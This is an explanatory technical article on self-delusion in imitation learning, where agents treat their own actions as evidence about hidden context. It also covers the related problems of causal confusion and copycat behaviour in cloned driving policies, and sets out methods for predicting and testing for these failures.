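# When learned agents mistake their own actions for evidence: how the error arises, how to test for it, and how well the remedies work

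## How an agent comes to treat its own action as evidence

In machine learning, self-delusion is an error in which an agent forms a false belief about the world by treating its own action as evidence. "Belief" here means only the probability that a model assigns to something. The error, also called auto-suggestive delusion or causal delusion, arises when a program learns to act by predicting the recorded actions of an expert who had information the program lacks. The expert's actions are good evidence of that information, so a well-trained program learns to infer it from them. When the program later acts for itself, it draws the same inference from its own action, even though that action was only a guess.

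*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives a driving example. Human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down on icy days, even when they cannot see ice on the road. A car trained on recordings of their driving does not receive the forecast. In the recordings, fast driving goes with ice-free roads, so when the car is driving fast, it may treat its own speed as evidence that there is no ice.

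### Learning to act from recordings

An agent is a system that receives observations, such as a camera image or a sentence typed by a user, and takes actions. Its policy is a function that maps what the agent has observed to a probability for each available action.

Engineers mostly obtain policies by training. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. In imitation learning, the agent receives demonstrations from an expert (a person or program already good at the task) instead of a reward, and learns to behave similarly. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) describes this contrast.

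Behavior cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. The designer records pairs of situations and expert actions, then trains a policy by ordinary supervised learning to predict the action from the situation. Training minimizes the sum of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action a in situation s. The method is appealing largely because it needs no reward and no contact with the environment during training. Its best-known weakness is drift, in which a small mistake takes the learner into a situation the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow, and mistakes accumulate. Self-delusion differs from drift because it requires a hidden context, a fact the expert knew when acting and the learner cannot see, such as the forecast in the driving example. Vuorio and colleagues point out that drift occurs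 even when the expert had no such private information.

A policy that cannot observe the context may still be able to infer it from experience, so designers often give it the whole history of the episode. A sequence model is the most general way to do this. Designers train it to predict each item in a sequence from all the items before it, as a language model predicts the next word. For an interactive task, the sequence is a record of alternating actions and observations, and the model treats both alike, as symbols to predict. A simple loop appears to turn this predictor into an agent. The loop samples the next action from the model's prediction of what the expert would do, carries it out, adds the action and the resulting observation to the record, and repeats.

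Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) examined whether this recipe is sound in *Shaking the foundations*. Conditioning on the whole record (updating on everything in it as evidence) is the best method on average for predicting an expert, but it fails in general for acting in the expert's place. They showed why using a game with just two boxes.

### Two boxes, a prize and a frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The variable θ is the number of the box with the prize, a is the number of the box somebody opens, and o is what they find inside. A modeler records many rounds played by an expert who knows θ and so always opens the box with the prize, then builds a probability model of the game. In the model, P(a | θ) is 1 when a = θ and 0 otherwise, and o is the prize exactly when a = θ.

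In the first case, the model only has to predict the expert, and θ is visible. Its only uncertain prediction is θ, with probability ½ for each box. Once θ is known, the model predicts both the expert's choice and the prize with certainty.

When the model watches the expert without seeing θ, it gives each box probability ½ before the expert moves. After the expert opens box 1, only θ = 1 is compatible with that choice, so P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1 and P(prize | a = 1) = 1. This inference is correct, because an observer who knows that the expert never errs should be certain of the prize before seeing inside the box.

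Next let the model choose, with θ visible again. It does what the expert did, opens box θ, and gets the prize every time.

The error arises when the model acts with θ hidden. It predicts that the expert would choose each box with probability ½, so it picks at random, which is reasonable. Its pick then goes into the record, and the model processes that pick just as it processed the expert's. The expert opens box a only when θ = a, so after opening box a the model computes P(θ = a | a) = 1 and P(prize | a) = 1. Had it picked the other box, it would have assigned that one a probability of 1 too, but the true chance of a prize is ½ either way.

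### Conditioning and intervening

A confounder misleads the model. This is a variable that influences both an action and what follows it, so that the two are correlated beyond any effect of the action. Pearl (2018) notes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that researchers have long seen unobserved confounders as the major obstacle to drawing causal conclusions from data. In the box game, the confounder is θ, which influences both the expert's choice of box and what that box contains. Every opened box in the recordings contains a prize, although opening a box does not put a prize in it.

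*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives an example from stock trading. A trader who knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall buys before a rise, sells before a fall, and profits either way. A model that learns from these trades without the trader's foreknowledge has only profitable trades to learn from, so it predicts a profit whether it buys or sells.

Judea Pearl's notation do(a), read as "set the action to a", distinguishes acting from observing. It stands for an intervention, in which somebody sets the action from outside the modeled causes, so its usual causes no longer influence it. The action still has its effects, so an intervention is evidence about those effects but not about the action's usual causes. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, writes a rational agent's options in this form. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) applies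 the distinction to imitation. Demonstrations come from the observational distribution, the imitator's own actions generate an interventional one, and hidden variables can make the two differ substantially.

For the boxes, the difference comes down to one term in Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence. Conditioning on the opened box gives

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) P(θ′),

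where the sum runs over both possible locations θ′. Take a = 1. The term P(a | θ) is 1 if the prize is in box 1 and 0 if it is in box 2, so the updated probability of box 1 is (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1. An agent that picked without knowing θ, however, was just as likely to pick box 1 wherever the prize was. Its P(a | θ) is the same number for both locations. That number appears above and below the line and cancels:

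P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = ½.

The prediction for what is in the box is the average over the two arrangements, each weighted by ½: P(prize | do(a)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The agent can still learn once it sees what is inside. With the symbol ∝ for "is proportional to", the two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

Both lines include the last factor because the agent has to remember which box it opened to learn anything from the frog. Intervening removes only the factor that treats the choice as evidence. If the agent opened box 1 and found a frog, intervening leads it to conclude that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning gives no answer, because the agent had given the frog probability zero, so both products are zero and the formula divides 0 by 0.

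Real data are noisier, which makes the error less obvious and longer-lasting. Suppose the expert opens the right box nine times in ten. The right box pays out three times in four, the wrong one pays out once in four, and the right box stays the same from round to round. A blind agent opens box 1 and gets nothing. The probability that box 1 is the right one should now be 25%, but the conditioning agent arrives at 75%, because it counts its own pick as nine-to-one evidence for box 1 and the failed payout as only three-to-one evidence against. It will probably open box 1 again, and that second pick raises its estimate to 96% before it sees whether the box pays out. Ortega and colleagues found this kind of lock-in when they simulated a five-armed bandit, a slot machine with five levers, where the conditioning agent often settled on a wrong lever.

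With θ in view, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction, since the choice has nothing left to reveal.

Vuorio and colleagues name two ways of acting over a whole episode. The conditional policy infers the hidden context from both past observations and past actions, as if the expert had chosen those actions. The interventional policy infers it only from the observations, which show how the world responded, and treats its own past actions as interventions. Perfect behavior cloning on full histories yields the conditional policy, so more training does not remove the bias. Ortega and colleagues stress that the bias remains no matter how expressive the model is or how much data it is trained on.

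A reinforcement learning agent can make the same mistake when it plans with a learned model of the world. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that enters a forest, meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability, and then hugs it or runs. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running, so a hug given without looking earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average. Suppose a model predicts reward from the actions alone, and its training data come from an agent that looked and hugged only teddies. Every hug in the data earns 1, so the model predicts 1 for a blind hug, four times the true average. Treating the actions as interventions corrects the estimate to 0.25. An agent that looked first could earn 0.5 on average, so correct inference does not make up for the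 missing observation.

### Why the causal order matters

To work out what an intervention does, one has to know what causes what, in addition to the recorded frequencies. In the box game the prize is in place before anyone chooses, so the order is θ, then a, then o.

In a different game, the player chooses first and a stagehand then puts the prize in the chosen box. Recordings of the two games would look identical. In half the rounds the player opens box 1 and the prize is there, and in the other half the player opens box 2 and the prize is there. But in the second game the choice determines the location, so P(θ | do(a)) equals P(θ | a), which is 1 for θ = a. An agent that picks at random and then becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked is right. Ortega and colleagues include this reversal to warn that the do-operator needs a causal story as well as a joint distribution. A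 learner could not work out which game it is in from more recordings of the same kind. They summarize the point by saying that imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions.

### The 2010 origin

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun first stated the problem in two papers that circulated as drafts before their publication in 2010. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) starts with a designer who has a good agent for each of several possible worlds but does not know which world is the real one. The natural solution is a Bayesian mixture, which holds a probability for each world, updates it after every symbol, and acts as the agent for a randomly drawn world would. This solution is optimal for pure prediction but fails for an agent that acts, because the mixture also updates on its own actions.

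They explain the error with the example of a statistician who fits a model to data and then draws a simulated sample from the model. She would never add that sample to her data and refit, since it only reflects what she already believed. But suppose she gives the sample to the source of the data, which then produces new data that depend on it. The new data are informative, and she needs the sample to interpret them. She must still leave the probability that her model gave to the sample out of the update, and this is the same term that cancels in the box game. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, express this in bits. Once the agent has issued an action, that action has probability 1 under every hypothesis, so it carries −log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information.

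Under Ortega and Braun's remedy, the Bayesian control rule, the agent still draws a world at random but updates only on the environment's responses. This removes the delusion but does not guarantee efficient exploration. Ortega and Braun construct a task in which an optimal planner identifies the true world in k actions, while their rule needs about 2^k.

Earlier control researchers had little reason to notice this problem. Ordinary decision theory and reinforcement learning treat the agent's choice as a setting the agent controls, outside the probability model, so nobody computes how likely the action was under each hypothesis. The question comes up when a single model assigns probabilities to both actions and observations, as sequence models do.

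Ortega and colleagues compare the intervention to a mechanism in the brain. When the motor system issues a command, it also sends a copy to sensory areas, which can then adjust for the sensations the movement will cause. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes such signals in animals from crickets to humans. A person's auditory cortex responds less to their own voice while they speak than to a recording of it played back later. The reduction is smaller in people with schizophrenia, and Whitford and Ford suggest that this may underlie a tendency to attribute sensations they produced themselves to somebody else. One hypothesis holds that the motor copy also explains why people cannot tickle themselves. This is less settled, since the data in *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* point to a general inhibition during self-touch rather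 than a precise prediction based on the copy. The comparison with intervention is also loose, because the motor copy lets the brain discount an effect of the action, whereas an agent that intervenes keeps the effects as evidence and discounts only the choice.

### Self-delusion, causal confusion and self-fulfilling predictions

In self-delusion, the agent's own action leads it to a false belief about a context it cannot see. Causal confusion, also called causal misidentification, can occur even when nothing is hidden. A cloned policy relies on a visible correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause, as when a car brakes because its own brake light is on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the two by the presence of latent variables. These variables cause self-delusion, whereas work on causal confusion implicitly assumes there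 are none. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because one can also model the misleading correlation as a hidden confounder acting on past states and present actions. A self-fulfilling prediction helps to bring about the outcome it predicts. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which then causes the bank to fail. A self-deluded agent's belief does not make itself true in this way; in the box game, the agent's confidence has no effect on where the prize is.

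## Judging in advance whether the training data will cause the error

A designer can often tell before training whether a cloned policy is likely to mistake its own actions for evidence. The risk depends mainly on how much the expert's actions reveal about the hidden context, compared with how much the observations reveal.

### The two policies over a whole history

Let hₜ be the record of everything before the agent's action number t. Let π_E(a | θ, h) be the probability that the expert, who knows the context θ, takes action a after the record h. The conditional and interventional policies both assign a probability to each possible context and then average the expert's behavior over the contexts:

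π(aₜ | hₜ) = Σ_θ P(θ | hₜ) π_E(aₜ | θ, hₜ).

They differ in the probability P(θ | hₜ) that goes into this average. With Π for a product over all earlier steps i, the two versions are

conditional: P(θ | hₜ) ∝ P(θ) Πᵢ π_E(aᵢ | θ, hᵢ) P(oᵢ | θ, hᵢ, aᵢ)

interventional: P(θ | hₜ) ∝ P(θ) Πᵢ P(oᵢ | θ, hᵢ, aᵢ)

As in the box game, the only difference is the factor π_E(aᵢ | θ, hᵢ), the expert's probability for a past action. This factor appears once in the box game, which has one choice, but a hundred times in an episode of a hundred steps, so the false evidence can accumulate.

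Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. For two contexts j and k, the log-odds ln[P(j)/P(k)] start at their prior value, and each observation adds a term. The conditional policy also adds ln[π_E(a | j)/π_E(a | k)] for each action.

### Five arms

The bandit that Ortega and colleagues simulated is simple enough to work through by hand. One of its five arms, chosen uniformly at random, is the best for the whole episode. The expert knows which arm it is, pulls it with probability 0.6, and pulls each other arm with probability 0.1. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75, and each other arm does so with probability 0.25.

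Suppose an agent that cannot see the best arm pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. Under the conditional policy, arm 3 has weight 1/5 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03, and each of the other four has weight 1/5 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The weights sum to 0.09, so the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 1/5 to 0.03/0.09 = 1/3, even though the pull failed. The interventional policy leaves out the factors 0.6 and 0.1, which gives weights of 0.05 for arm 3 and 0.15 for each other arm, and the probability falls to 0.05/0.65 = 1/13.

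The rise comes from the action, which multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any one other arm by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The failure multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so together they double the odds. Had the arm paid, the odds would have gone up by a factor of 6 × 3 = 18. The conditional policy therefore raises the odds of the arm it has just pulled whether or not that arm pays.

Each policy pulls an arm with probability 0.1 plus half the probability it assigns to that arm being best. After the failed pull, the chance of pulling arm 3 again rises from 20% to 27% under the conditional policy and falls to 14% under the interventional policy. After five failed pulls of arm 3 in a row, the conditional policy assigns a probability of 89% to arm 3 being best, and the interventional policy assigns about 0.1%.

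Ortega and colleagues print three sample runs of twenty pulls for each policy, with arm 1 as the best arm. In one run, the conditional policy pulled arm 3 nineteen times, although that arm gave a reward only five times. In another it pulled arm 2 fourteen times, and in the third it found arm 1. In all three of its runs, the interventional policy tried several arms early and pulled arm 1 at least four times in the last five rounds. These runs show how the conditional policy can get stuck, but three are too few to estimate how often it does.

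### When a wrong belief sustains itself

One bad update does little harm if later feedback corrects it. To see whether it will, suppose the agent is almost certain that arm w is best, when the best arm is actually b. Let p be the expert's probability of pulling the best arm and q its probability of pulling each other arm. Let e be the chance of misleading feedback, meaning that a wrong arm gives a reward or the best arm does not. The agent acts as the expert would if w were best, so it pulls w with probability p and b with probability q.

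A pull of w adds ln(p/q) to the log-odds of w against b, and a pull of b subtracts the same amount. A pull of any other arm adds nothing, because the expert would be equally likely to make it whether w or b were best. On average, the actions add (p − q) ln(p/q) per round.

Feedback distinguishes w from b only when the agent pulls one of the two, which happens with probability p + q. In that case, the feedback is correct with probability 1 − e, which subtracts ln((1 − e)/e), and wrong with probability e, which adds the same amount. On average, feedback subtracts (p + q)(1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e) per round.

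The wrong belief therefore holds, on average, if

(p − q) ln(p/q) > (p + q)(1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e).

With p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and e = 0.25, the left side is 0.90 and the right side is 0.38, so the belief grows stronger. This condition follows by arithmetic from the set-up of Ortega and colleagues, but they do not report it.

It also has a simpler form. Divide both sides by p + q. Each side then has the form ln(x) × (x − 1)/(x + 1), with x = p/q on the left and x = (1 − e)/e on the right. For x above 1 this expression rises with x, so as long as feedback is right more often than wrong, the condition is the same as

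p/q > (1 − e)/e.

A wrong belief sustains itself when the agent treats one of its own actions as stronger evidence than one observation. In the bandit, the action counts for 6 and the observation for 3.

The interventional policy does not treat its own actions as evidence, so its log-odds in favor of the wrong arm fall by 0.38 per round on average. At that rate, even a 99 to 1 belief in the wrong arm falls to 1 to 1 in about a dozen rounds.

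For five arms, the condition gives these limits:

| How often the expert pulls the best arm | Rate of misleading feedback above which a wrong belief sustains itself |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 14.3% |
| 40% | 27.3% |
| 30% | 36.8% |

The error gets worse with more options. If the expert still pulls the best arm 60% of the time but there are fifty arms, each wrong arm gets less than 1% of the pulls, so a single pull is much stronger evidence that the arm is best. The limit drops from 14.3% to 1.3%.

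### A sharp boundary

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested this bandit over a grid of expert error rates and misleading-feedback rates. They ran five-armed bandits for 2,000 steps and averaged over 100 trials. For each setting, they recorded whether the learner ended up making mistakes more often than the expert. They computed the learners directly from the two formulas instead of training networks, so the experiment shows how the formulas themselves behave in the long run.

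The interventional learner matched the expert except where feedback was misleading exactly half the time and so carried no information. The conditional learner matched the expert in some regions and failed in others, with abrupt boundaries between them. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it chose the correct arm in about one episode in five.

The arithmetic above explains why the boundary is sharp. The long-run outcome depends on whether the average change in the log-odds is positive or negative. For an expert who is right 60% of the time, raising the rate of misleading feedback from 13% to 16% moves that average from −0.09 to +0.11 per round. A change of either size has little effect in a single round, but over 2,000 rounds the accumulated change outweighs luck.

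The calculated limits need not match the map exactly, because Swamy and colleagues also made their learners explore. A learner played an arm other than the one it had chosen with a probability equal to the expert's error rate. With the 60% expert, a learner convinced that a wrong arm is correct then pulls it only 40% of the time, so it confirms its own belief less often. This raises the limit from 14% to about 20%, still below the 25% in the original bandit. Their published code, *SequIL*, includes a notebook for rerunning the experiment.

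Swamy and colleagues worry that this sensitivity makes the failure hard to predict. It is easy to predict in a bandit with known probabilities, but the designer of a real task has only rough estimates of p, q and e. If those estimates are near the boundary, it is safer to assume the policy will fail.

### Why a noisier expert is safer to clone

On the map, the conditional learner succeeded over a wider range of feedback as the expert became less reliable. An expert who errs more often has a lower p/q, so each action is weaker evidence about the context, and the agent is misled less when it mistakes its own actions for evidence.

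Swamy and colleagues attribute the same result to the overlap between the expert's behavior and the learner's. A reliable expert almost never pulls a wrong arm many times in a row, so the recordings hardly contain the histories that a confused learner produces. A noisy expert behaves more like someone who does not know the best arm. Earlier theory had shown that cloning works when no history is much more likely under either the expert or the learner than under the other.

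Vuorio and colleagues varied the same two kinds of noise. Their expert ranged from perfect to completely random, and the best arm's chance of giving a reward ranged from 1 to 1/2. The conditional policy matched the expert only where the expert's randomness exceeded the environment's, which is the condition that p/q < (1 − e)/e expresses.

However, a noisier expert gives the clone a worse policy to imitate. With 25% misleading feedback, the expert in the five-armed bandit would have to be right less than 43% of the time before wrong beliefs faded, and few designers would choose an expert that poor for demonstrations.

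A better option may be an expert that was trained under noise but does not act randomly. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts that had access to the full physical state of a simulated humanoid or dog, then trained policies to imitate them from recent images. The imitators acted under a fixed amount of random motor noise. Some experts trained under more noise than this produced better imitators than the expert trained under the same amount. The gain was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the imitators' environment had no noise.

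Song and colleagues suggest that practicing with noise makes an expert act more consistently across similar states, so it matters less if the learner cannot tell those states apart. They trained their imitators on-policy, with the expert labeling situations the imitator had reached, so the gain did not come from curing self-delusion. It is still a reason to prefer an expert whose choices depend less on details the learner cannot see.

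One can also withhold the information from the demonstrator. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), people played maze games while seeing only their immediate surroundings, and steered a robot inserting pegs while a mask covered the shape of the hole. These demonstrators had to explore, and policies cloned from them did better on new mazes and shapes than policies cloned from demonstrators who saw everything. Zisselman and colleagues also prove an upper bound on a clone's shortfall on new tasks, with a term that grows with √(I/m), where I is the amount of task information the demonstrator used and m is the number of tasks demonstrated.

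Their policies saw the full, unmasked images, so the experiment tested generalization, not self-delusion. But the same step would also address the error caused by a hidden context. A demonstrator who doesn't know the context has to infer it from observations. If the learner receives the same observations, the demonstrator's actions give it no further information about the context, so it has no reason to treat its own actions as evidence.

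### Why more data or a larger model does not help

Because perfect cloning yields the conditional policy, more recordings and a larger network only bring the clone closer to that policy. Vuorio and colleagues checked this on the five-armed bandit with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of the episode. They generated new expert episodes for every training update to rule out overfitting. Averaged over ten training runs, the network's choices closely followed the conditional formula, both on the expert's episodes and on its own. The network performed much worse than the expert on its own episodes. Since the conditional formula is the best possible predictor of the expert, a low error on held-out recordings does not rule out this poor performance.

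More capacity also doesn't remove a different limit, on how well a learner can match a teacher that has more information. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, studied a way of training language models in which one model plays both teacher and student. The teacher sees privileged information, such as a reference answer, while the student sees only the question. Training pushes the student's word-by-word probabilities toward the teacher's.

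They proved that the training loss is the sum of two parts. The student can reduce the first by learning. The second is the mutual information between the teacher's next word and the privileged information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This part depends only on the teacher, so no student of any size can reduce it. In the box game it would be one bit, because the expert's choice reveals which of two equally likely boxes holds the prize.

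In Yang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on validation questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then fell. Over 100 steps, the student model referred more and more often to a "reference solution" that nobody had shown it. This failure is related to self-delusion but arises differently, because the student was trained on its own output. Yang and colleagues attribute it to noise in individual updates, which gradually teaches the student to associate questions with particular answers it should not know.

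### A checklist

Self-delusion can occur only if the demonstrator knew something the learner cannot see, although drift and causal confusion can occur either way. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states formally that cloning can reach the expert's performance when the learner's inputs include everything that drove the expert's actions, and that it can fail when unobserved confounders remain. The designer should therefore list what the demonstrator had access to, such as a weather forecast, a wider view of the road, the true state of a simulator, or an answer key in a prompt.

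Answer keys and hints are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the recorded actions. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, trained language-model agents to match the same model when it had a written hint in its prompt. With the hint, the model solved one music task in two turns by fetching a list of recommendations, counting the artists, and submitting the most frequent one. The trained agent, which had no hint, also finished confidently in two turns, but it looked up playlists instead, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never assigned. In the worst case, agents trained this way scored below the untrained model.

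The demonstrator's private information does no harm if the learner can work it out from what it sees, as the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) points out. The risk is greater the more the information presupposes the solution. If the demonstrator had private information, the remaining questions help judge how much it matters.

**Does the hidden fact persist through the episode?** If it changes at random at every step, past actions carry no information about its present value, so the agent can neither delude itself by reading them nor learn anything useful from them. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives an example in which a demonstrator's action always equals a hidden coin flip. A clone that takes each action half the time matches the demonstrator's action frequencies, but its actions match the coin only by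 chance. Adding the coin to the learner's record solves the problem, but a longer record of past actions would not.

A fact that stays fixed, like the best arm in the bandit, makes both correct learning and self-delusion possible. A fact that changes predictably is similar, because old observations still help determine its present value. Song and colleagues compare predictable and random change for a sensor that occasionally gives a wrong reading. If the hidden state evolves deterministically, the learner's uncertainty shrinks quickly as readings accumulate. If the state changes at random, old readings become less informative, and in the worst case no amount of memory can compensate for the faulty ones. In their noisy humanoid task, giving the imitator four recent images instead of two did not help.

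**How deterministic was the expert?** The size of the delusion depends on how differently the expert would have acted had the hidden fact been different. Vuorio and colleagues expect large delusion when the expert is deterministic and the environment is random, but a deterministic expert's actions may not depend on the hidden fact. For example, if an expert always brakes at red lights whatever the forecast, its braking reveals nothing about the weather and the extra factor cancels.

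A designer who can run the expert both with and without the private information can measure how much that information affects the expert's actions. Su and colleagues took successful runs on tasks that the untrained model could not solve, computed the log-probability of each action with a hint in the prompt, and subtracted its log-probability without the hint. In 78% of the runs, exactly one turn accounted for at least a fifth of the total difference, and no run had more than three such turns. The average difference over all actions can therefore be small even when the hint determined the one action that mattered.

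The error is negligible when the observations identify the context before the agent has to choose an action that depends on it. Ortega and colleagues note that observations are this informative in many domains, which in effect makes the context visible. Vuorio and colleagues tested this with a simulated running robot. The expert knew the target speed, while the learner saw only a signal of whether it was running too fast or too slow. When the signal was always right, plain cloning did as well as training with an expert the learner could query. They had to randomize the signal 20% of the time to make the confounding problem appear. Swamy and colleagues had reported a gap between the two methods even with the reliable signal, but Vuorio and colleagues suggest it may have come from drift after training on few demonstrations.

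Observations can also be informative in only some of the places where the policy needs them. Vuorio and colleagues warn of contexts that always affect the expert's behavior but affect the environment only in some situations. For example, a driver who has heard about ice may slow down for the whole journey, though the ice covers only two bends. A cloned policy could treat its own speed as evidence about ice for miles before it reached a bend where it could observe the road's condition.

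A designer can estimate how informative the observations are by training a separate model to predict the hidden fact from them, if the fact was recorded for some episodes. Those episodes should come from a policy that did not know the fact, because an expert's informed choices affect what the sensors show. Vuorio and colleagues describe a simulated four-legged robot whose expert runs straight toward a goal that the learner can sense only through a noisy signal. The robot's path in the expert's recordings reveals the goal, so a predictor trained on them could score well without using the signal.

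## Testing a cloned policy for causal confusion and copying

Unlike self-delusion, causal confusion does not require a hidden context, because the policy relies on the wrong part of its observations. Designers easily miss the error because a policy can predict recorded actions better than other policies and still perform worse when it acts.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the error with two imaginary cars. One car's network receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other car has an identical network, but the dashboard is masked. Both networks predict the recorded actions well, but only the car with the masked dashboard drives well. The other car's network has learned to brake only when the light is on, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian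 who steps out while the light is off.

In the recordings, the light predicts braking well because drivers hold the brake for many frames in a row. Braking in one frame turns on the light for the next, when the driver is probably still braking. De Haan and colleagues call the light a nuisance variable, an input that correlates with the expert's action without influencing it. The correlation also holds in demonstrations kept out of training, because the same expert produced them. It no longer holds once the network drives, because the light then depends on the network's own braking.

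The telltale sign is that additional input lowers the error on held-out demonstrations but makes the policy behave worse in use. Overfitting, by contrast, raises the held-out error.

Often the misleading input is the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light that turns green. Suppose the recording has 100 frames, and the driver brakes for the first 50 and accelerates for the rest. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once, at frame 51. A policy that responds to the light but misclassifies it in 2% of frames is wrong about twice, so training favors copying. When the two policies drive, the one that responds to the light moves off almost as soon as it turns green, while the copying policy starts with the brake on and keeps repeating that action.

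Wen and colleagues expect copying when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover past actions from its input. Those actions don't have to be included explicitly, because two successive camera images can show whether the car was braking.

### Adding the previous action to five standard tasks

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on MountainCar (in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and recorded it. They then trained two networks of the same design on the recordings, but gave only one the previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added the action as an extra entry in the list of numbers describing the state, and the other network received random noise in its place. In the Atari games,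 they drew the action as a symbol on the screen, and the other network received the ordinary screen.

All the networks reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. Networks that didn't receive the previous action as an input earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the network that received the previous action had a lower held-out loss but earned a lower reward than the one that didn't.

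These are small, old tasks, and the researchers added the misleading input themselves to stand in for memory, brake lights and other inputs that reveal the past.

In MountainCar, the strength of each input's correlation with the expert's action in the recordings did not distinguish the true causes from the misleading input. De Haan and colleagues measured how many bits of information each input carried about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action, the misleading input, carried 0.654.

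Standard causal discovery methods measure how much information each input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three values then fell below 0.03 bits, which would wrongly imply that none of the inputs was a cause. They fell because a MountainCar state follows exactly from the previous state and action, so it adds no information once those are known. De Haan and colleagues conclude that someone has to intervene, for example by letting candidate policies act and comparing their rewards.

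### Copied steering, braking and acceleration

Engineers saw this behavior in driving systems before it was called causal confusion. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) traces reports of copied steering to 2006 and of copied braking to 2017 and 2018. It describes a latching effect, in which a robot that begins to brake keeps braking.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) cloned an automated driver in the simulator CARLA for *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. In the recordings, a car stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped in the next frame. The cloned policies learned to associate low speed with no acceleration, so they stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues named this the inertia problem, and *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous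 Driving* (2023) classes it as a special case of causal confusion. Removing speed from the input is not an easy fix, because a policy needs its speed to determine whether to accelerate or brake.

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, made the comparison that de Haan and colleagues regard as especially revealing. They trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames, with the game's navigation system as the expert. They ran each policy ten times at each of eight new locations. If a car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, and they counted an intervention. Two of the policies had the same architecture and received an overhead view of the road, but only one also received the car's past positions.

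| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity here is the average negative log of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. If the logarithms are natural, the policy with history typically gave that action a probability of 43%, and the policy without history gave it 37%. The policy with history predicted the expert better, but it drove about half as far and collided nearly twice as often. The spreads for collisions are wide and overlap, so the exact collision ratio is unreliable, but all three driving measures favor the policy without history.

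Wang and colleagues had also disturbed the expert's driving every 30 seconds so that the recordings would include examples of recovery. This precaution is meant to reduce drift, but the gap between prediction and driving still appeared.

### How to run the test

The first step is to compute two scores for each policy. The open-loop score is the prediction error on held-out demonstrations, where every input comes from the expert's past. The closed-loop score measures how well the policy performs when its own actions affect what it sees next. A gap between the two does not establish causal confusion, because ordinary drift also produces one. The designer should train versions that differ only in the suspect input and check whether that input improves the open-loop score but worsens the closed-loop one. Each version needs several training runs, because Codevilla and colleagues found that performance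 varied considerably with the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

Scoring a policy that sees only the history also helps. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, cite an earlier finding that a simple network using the car's own motion could outscore elaborate driving systems. If such a network does well on a test set, another policy's good score there is little evidence that it attends to the road.

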